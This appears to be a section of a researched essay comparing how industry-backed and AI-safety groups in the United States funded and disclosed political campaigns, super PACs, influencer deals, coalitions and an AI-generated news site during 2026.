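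Even the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted different things. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult. Another OpenAI employee, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, looked forward to a galaxy of many superintelligences and promised to fight any permanent pause. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that people had to slow down a "deadly race" in order to survive.

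These disagreements are good evidence that no single donor directs the groups, but they do not rule out joint planning. Groups that disagree about nearly everything can still organise a letter together. A donor might also fund rival groups to see which approach works.

The disputes over money are harder to reconcile with a centrally run campaign. Campaigners have complained for years that Open Philanthropy avoided groups that wanted to stop the AI companies. Some said that even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the field began, could no longer get funding from it. They also said that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy groups even slightly right of centre, which would make it an unlikely sponsor of the conservative infiltration that The Dossier described. These complaints come from people who wanted the money or sympathised with those who did. Most predate Open Philanthropy's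 renaming as Coefficient Giving, so its policy may have changed since.

The pattern of spending suggests that donors were not mainly trying to manufacture public demand for a slowdown. In 2025 the director of the Center for AI Policy estimated that the field had about three researchers for every advocate working on American AI governance. He complained that good proposals had nobody to turn them into bills or argue for them in Congress. He had an obvious interest in more money for advocates, but a donor whose main aim was to create that demand would probably have hired campaigners first.

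## Industry use of the same tactics, and what each side discloses

Investors in AI have readily funded campaigners, which AI safety donors may have been slow to do. In August 2025 a group of these investors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI and campaigns against those who don't. It started with more than $100 million, about a quarter of what Coefficient Giving is estimated to have granted for AI safety that year.

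Safety advocates point to such groups when critics accuse them of running an influence campaign. Tyler Johnston (2026) wrote in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". Johnston runs the Midas Project, which OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, and publishes its investigations in the newsletter Model Republic. He has good evidence for much of what he alleges, but the safety side also has donors it will not name.

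### Leading the Future

The super PAC's backers include Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and the investor Ron Conway. By April 2026 it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). All of the $25 million that the main super PAC raised in the first quarter came from a16z and its two founders.

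According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, this strategy was modelled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Fairshake built a fund large enough to punish candidates who wanted strict rules, and it rewarded friendly candidates in both parties.

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI bill and was running for Congress. It spent $8.2 million against him, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Sledge found that Leading the Future and its pro-regulation rival, Public First, together spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. On those figures, Public First's network spent about $13 million, well over Leading the Future's total, but Bores lost the Democratic primary in June. The winner,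 Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans AI super PACs had backed also lost in November. Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", though voters had already rejected Public First's own candidate in the race on which the two networks spent the most.

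Leading the Future's super PACs name their donors, but it is much harder to find out whom they have paid. In *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, announced a complaint to the Federal Election Commission. It accused two affiliates, American Mission and Think Big, of using shell companies to conceal what they were buying. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports that each had sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations that gave mail centres as their addresses. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) repeats a figure from Sledge's analysis that more than $30 million had gone through such companies by late October. Whether this broke the law is for the commission to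 decide, but it prevents the public from seeing who made the advertisements.

OpenAI says that it neither funds nor directs Leading the Future, and that the Brockmans donated in a personal capacity. WIRED reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped set up the super PAC. Lehane says he is no longer involved in its daily decisions. The journalist Garrison Lovely, a critic of OpenAI, collected these statements in his newsletter, Obsolete. He also quoted Dave Kasten, a policy strategist in Washington, who wrote that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. If so, OpenAI gains influence from the group while remaining able to deny responsibility for its conduct.

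OpenAI's own employees did more to weaken the super PAC Leading the Future than outside critics did. The Brockmans had promised it $50 million, but at the end of September 2026 news broke that Greg Brockman would not complete the gift. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, attributed his decision to an intense backlash, and Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, used internal Slack messages to trace the pressure from staff. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that some OpenAI workers had already given money to the pro-regulation side. Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter.

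### Build American AI and its influencers

Leading the Future has a non-profit arm, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) described plans for a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal AI rules instead of state ones.

In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. She knew about the campaign because someone had tried to recruit her. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, complained in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) that the posts did not disclose the payments and that the agencies had sought "left-of-center" influencers.

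American election law does not generally require influencers to disclose that a political group has paid for a post, so the arrangement may well have been legal. But a viewer who hears a familiar creator worry about China will assume that the creator raised the subject unprompted. Even if some of the influencers believed what they said, their posts created the same false impression as the people whom Entergy's contractors paid to fill a hearing room in New Orleans.

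Build American AI has also boasted of nearly a million "grassroots" supporters, whom it found largely through paid advertising, according to Johnston. This is a weaker complaint, because people can sincerely join a cause after seeing an advertisement, and FLI's Protect What's Human campaign also combines advertising with a mailing list.

Lorenz and Johnston later reported links between Build American AI and two accounts on X. One mocked "doomers", while the other, called John Doomer, posed as one. According to Obsolete, the John Doomer account posted a picture of an assault rifle two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman's property. If people working against AI regulation ran that account, they invented a violent opponent and let the public blame their real opponents, which is worse than hiding a donor.

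### OpenAI's coalition for parents and children

In early 2026 the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child safety groups around the United States to endorse policy proposals. Wilkins, in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, described a San Francisco Standard investigation which found that lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the coalition and that OpenAI was paying for it. Organisers at several groups said nobody had told them. The proposals closely resembled a California measure that OpenAI supported.

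At least two groups withdrew their support when they found out about OpenAI's role. One organiser described "a very grimy feeling" and called the coalition's emails "pretty misleading". Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, learned of the company's role beforehand and declined to join. He thought parents, advocates and health professionals should decide how to regulate AI for children, without OpenAI.

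The groups that signed had read the proposals, but OpenAI concealed the sponsor from them. Because their names made the campaign look broad, this fits the definition of astroturf better than anything critics have documented on the safety side. The closest case there is Humans First, if its website did omit its founders' connection to the Center for AI Safety. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, by contrast, names its co-founders on its front page.

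### The news site without reporters

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode received an email from a reporter named Michael Chen, who wanted written answers for an article about an AI bill in Tennessee. Calvin forwarded it to Johnston, who concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that Chen was a computer program and that the publication, The Wire by Acutus, probably had no human reporters.

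Johnston ran the site's 94 articles through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated text. It classified 69% as entirely AI-generated, another 28% as partly so, and three articles as human work. Such detectors can be wrong, so the site's own code is better evidence. The files that Acutus sent to every visitor's browser included a form with suggested questions for an "AI interviewer" and a button for generating a draft. A publicly accessible database recorded the editing of each article. The median review took 44 seconds from the first correction to the last. Acutus published 42 articles even though the automated reviewer had marked them as needing revision.

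The evidence about who was behind Acutus is thinner. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to the site, and Patrick Hynes, head of the Republican public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Acutus also quoted Hynes as a source and published articles that suited Novus's clients, among them the pharmaceutical industry's trade group. Novus's clients also included Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. About 15% of the articles dealt with AI, and they criticised Anthropic and the states that regulate AI. Johnston inferred from these links that OpenAI's super PAC "appears to be funding" the site.

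That inference resembles those that critics draw from maps of AI safety donors. A public relations firm can have many clients, and one client is not responsible for the firm's work for another. Futurism called the connection "not a smoking gun", and Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) noted that the most direct tie was to Novus. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* went further than Johnston and described a trail of ownership that seemed to lead back to OpenAI. PauseAI was not a neutral judge, since it had received an email from "Michael Chen" and had been attacked by Acutus.

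Leading the Future partly confirmed the link. It said that it had not known about Acutus, that an outside supplier appeared to have used the site, and that it had dismissed the supplier. Somebody working for the network therefore probably used Acutus, but the response does not show that the network ordered this or that OpenAI knew. Payments through Delaware companies matter because they make it harder for outsiders to see which suppliers the network employs.

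Johnston had a stake in the story as well. Tom's Hardware identifies the Midas Project as an AI safety non-profit, and Johnston wrote that an anonymous account from the same political circle had already targeted him. One reader admired the investigation but thought Acutus was probably too obscure to do much harm, and asked Model Republic to state who wrote it and where its money came from. The request was reasonable, since Model Republic investigates hidden sponsors. Johnston's findings about the code do not depend on his motives, because anyone could have opened the same files, but his inference about OpenAI depends much more on the reader's trust.

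### Who attacked safety advocates after Coxon resigned

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that the people developing AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His posts had received 173 million views by 25 September. Geoffrey Hinton and others had left AI companies with warnings before, but none had reached so many people. Fortune (2026) attributed the difference mainly to timing. Public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, so Coxon was addressing people already angry with the industry.

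Some people suspected a campaign behind Coxon's posts. Obsolete replied that no astroturf operation could produce over 100 million views in a day. Such a figure is good evidence of genuine interest, but an organised group could still have helped the posts spread early on.

A wave of hostile posts about AI safety groups followed. To find out who was behind it, Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", and criticising the testing group METR. He found that the frequency of all nine rose sharply after Coxon resigned.

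Johnston concluded that accounts tied to the industry or the White House had produced or promoted much of this material. They included Leading the Future, a16z, the podcast that David Sacks co-hosts, and Innovation Council Action. The last is part of a $100 million effort by a former Trump aide to promote the president's AI agenda, which Bloomberg Law's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) described at its launch.

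The analysis helps identify vocal critics, but it does not prove that they planned the attacks together. Johnston found accounts by searching for hostile phrases, so his sample cannot show how much of the wider criticism came from people with no stake in AI. The simultaneous rise is weak evidence of planning because everyone was reacting to the same news, including Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. Johnston also reported that several active critics had no known ties to the industry, and that a few were on the left and thought safety fears were industry hype. A similar search for posts praising Coxon would probably have found many people whose employers share a donor.

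Johnston's list includes documented shared funding, since a16z pays for much of Leading the Future. But a shared funder does not prove that groups planned together, either here or in the Stanford Review's case against Encode and Guidelight.

### The companies' own open letter

The industry has also used open letters. On 24 July 2026 Microsoft led *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter defending models that anyone can download, run and modify. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies among the signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. He thought they wanted to stop the American government from restricting such models on safety grounds.

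The signatories argued that closed models are not automatically safe, because outsiders cannot see how they fail and someone may still steal them. They also warned that relying on a few providers would create single points of failure, and said that open models let many researchers look for weaknesses and develop safeguards. They defended distillation (training one model on another's output) as an ordinary technique that policymakers should not confuse with theft. Anthropic, which wanted tighter controls on distillation, did not sign.

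The letter resembles FLI's in method, but readers could see that the names belonged to companies and guess what many of them stood to gain. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and a startup saves money by building on a free one. This made the letter more open than *Pacing the Frontier*, whose readers could not have known that OpenAI had helped with the wording.

### Public First and Anthropic's money

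The main pro-regulation network, Public First, started a few months after Leading the Future and hoped to raise at least $50 million, according to a launch report quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. It consists of a 501(c)(4), Public First Action, and three super PACs, one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reported that, by early July 2026, the two largest AI networks said they had raised more than $200 million between them. If Leading the Future still accounted for about $140 million of that, Public First had roughly $60 million.

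Much of the money came from Anthropic. The company gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and announced another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Its CEO, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which disclosed the gift (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026).

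Anthropic donated to Public First Action on the condition that the money not be spent on influencing federal elections. This condition has less effect than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for the group's polling and public education, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

The safety side's clearest failure of disclosure is not naming those other donors. In the spring of 2026, Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Anthropic was the non-profit's only publicly known donor, and its money could not be used for elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from others. Public First Action declined to name them.

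Of the AI groups that Transformer examined, only Public First Action was channelling money from unnamed donors into super PACs, which is dark money in the strict sense. Build American AI also conceals its donors, but Leading the Future does not depend on it for election money. Public First Action's position is particularly awkward because its website lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its most important policy issue. Michael Cohen, a researcher at Berkeley who openly gave $500,000 to one of the super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". He was right, but Build American AI could say the same. Transformer's criticism is more credible because Coefficient Giving funds the publication.

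#### Whether Anthropic's donations are industry money

*The AI Industry's Influence Operation*, published by the Campaign Legal Center on 29 September 2026, places Anthropic alongside OpenAI, Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz rather than in a separate safety camp. It counts them all among a small group of donors who had given more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups. The study groups them together on the grounds that they all expect to profit from AI and therefore have an interest in how governments regulate it.

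This classification is sensible because Anthropic was worth close to $1 trillion and has a financial interest in the rules, even if its concern about safety is sincere. Public First Action's spokesman has complained that "anti-regulatory voices" are trying to buy the election, but the complaint is less persuasive because the group has itself taken $40 million from an AI company.

The single total, however, combines donors on opposing sides. Anthropic paid for campaigns supporting rules that a16z was paying to prevent, so their donations partly cancelled each other out. The main concern in the study was that a few rich donors drown out everyone else, which could be true even when those donors disagree. But a voter trying to understand the contest over Bores would need to know which donors were on which side.

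### Creators on the safety side

Safety groups also pay people to make videos. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 views, while one paid collaboration with an established creator got 1.6 million. FLI has funded 30 media projects, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for experienced creators, required participants to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, including job losses and catastrophe.

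The 60% rule probably influences creators more than a single advertisement would, since it affects most of what their followers see for two months. It leaves them free to reach their own conclusions. Hank Green, whose science channel published a paid post with ControlAI, nonetheless said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

ControlAI and FLI discuss this spending publicly, and nobody appears to have caught either of them using an agency to place unlabelled posts. But people watching a short video won't have read FLI's application form, so disclosure would be most useful in the video itself. It is unclear how consistently the 30 projects identify FLI there.

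### The two sides compared

| Group or campaign | Legal form | Known sums | Are the donors named? | Were audiences told who paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PACs | Over $140 million raised with affiliates by April 2026 | Yes | Yes, but Delaware companies obscure its suppliers |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) | Offers of $5,000 a video; total unknown | No | Not in the influencer campaign WIRED exposed |
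| Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition | Coalition set up by OpenAI's lawyers | Unknown | OpenAI, after press reports | Not when it sought endorsements |
| Acutus | Anonymous website | Unknown | No | No |
| Open-weights letter | Open letter | None known | Companies signed by name | Yes |
| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) | $40 million from Anthropic; at least $5.5 million from others | Only Anthropic | Super PAC filings show the non-profit, not its donors |
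| Public First's super PACs | Super PACs | Includes $1 million from Amodei and $500,000 from Cohen | Direct donors only | Partly |
| Creators funded by ControlAI and FLI | Sponsorships and grants from non-profits | FLI planned $100,000 a month | The two funders are public | Sometimes; practice across FLI's projects is unclear |

The industry's side has raised more money and has the worst documented cases of deceiving an audience. But Leading the Future has disclosed more than Public First about who pays for election campaigns.

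### What "both sides do it" can and cannot defend

Johnston's reply is effective against the claim that AI safety groups are unusually manipulative. Sacks, for instance, has accused them of spreading "propaganda" with donors' money, and has since launched his own AI super PAC. If using rich donors, friendly experts and paid videos were enough to discredit a cause, it would discredit his too.

The reply does not help a voter who wants to know who paid for an advertisement. Build American AI hides its donors, but that does not make Public First Action's donors any easier to identify. Nor does Public First's secrecy make OpenAI's treatment of the child safety groups any more honest. Talk of two sides also spreads blame too widely, since Encode did not choose Public First's donors and most of OpenAI's employees had nothing to do with the Parents and Kids coalition.

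A better defence of anonymity is that donors may have reason to fear reprisals. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court let a civil rights group withhold its membership list from a hostile state government because exposed members had lost jobs and faced violence. An AI company employee who gives to a group that opposes the company's president might have a milder version of this fear, and OpenAI's demand for information about Encode's funders may have added to it. But Public First Action did not offer this explanation to Transformer, and several AI company employees gave to its super PACs under their own names. The case for secrecy is also weaker when large gifts pay for election advertising. Even in *Citizens United* (2010), the decision that opened the way to super PACs, eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules because voters need to know who is speaking to them.

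The forms of concealment also differ in seriousness. People who know that Public First Action has secret donors can treat its advertisements with suspicion, but those who answered Michael Chen's questions did not know they had reason to be suspicious.

The Campaign Legal Center wants rules that would make political money easier to trace. One rule would require disclosure of the original donors behind any money that a non-profit passes to a super PAC. This would expose Public First Action's backers but reveal little about Leading the Future. A rule requiring super PACs to report the suppliers behind their shell companies would show what Leading the Future buys. Neither rule would cover Build American AI's influencers, so a third would have to require them to label paid political posts.
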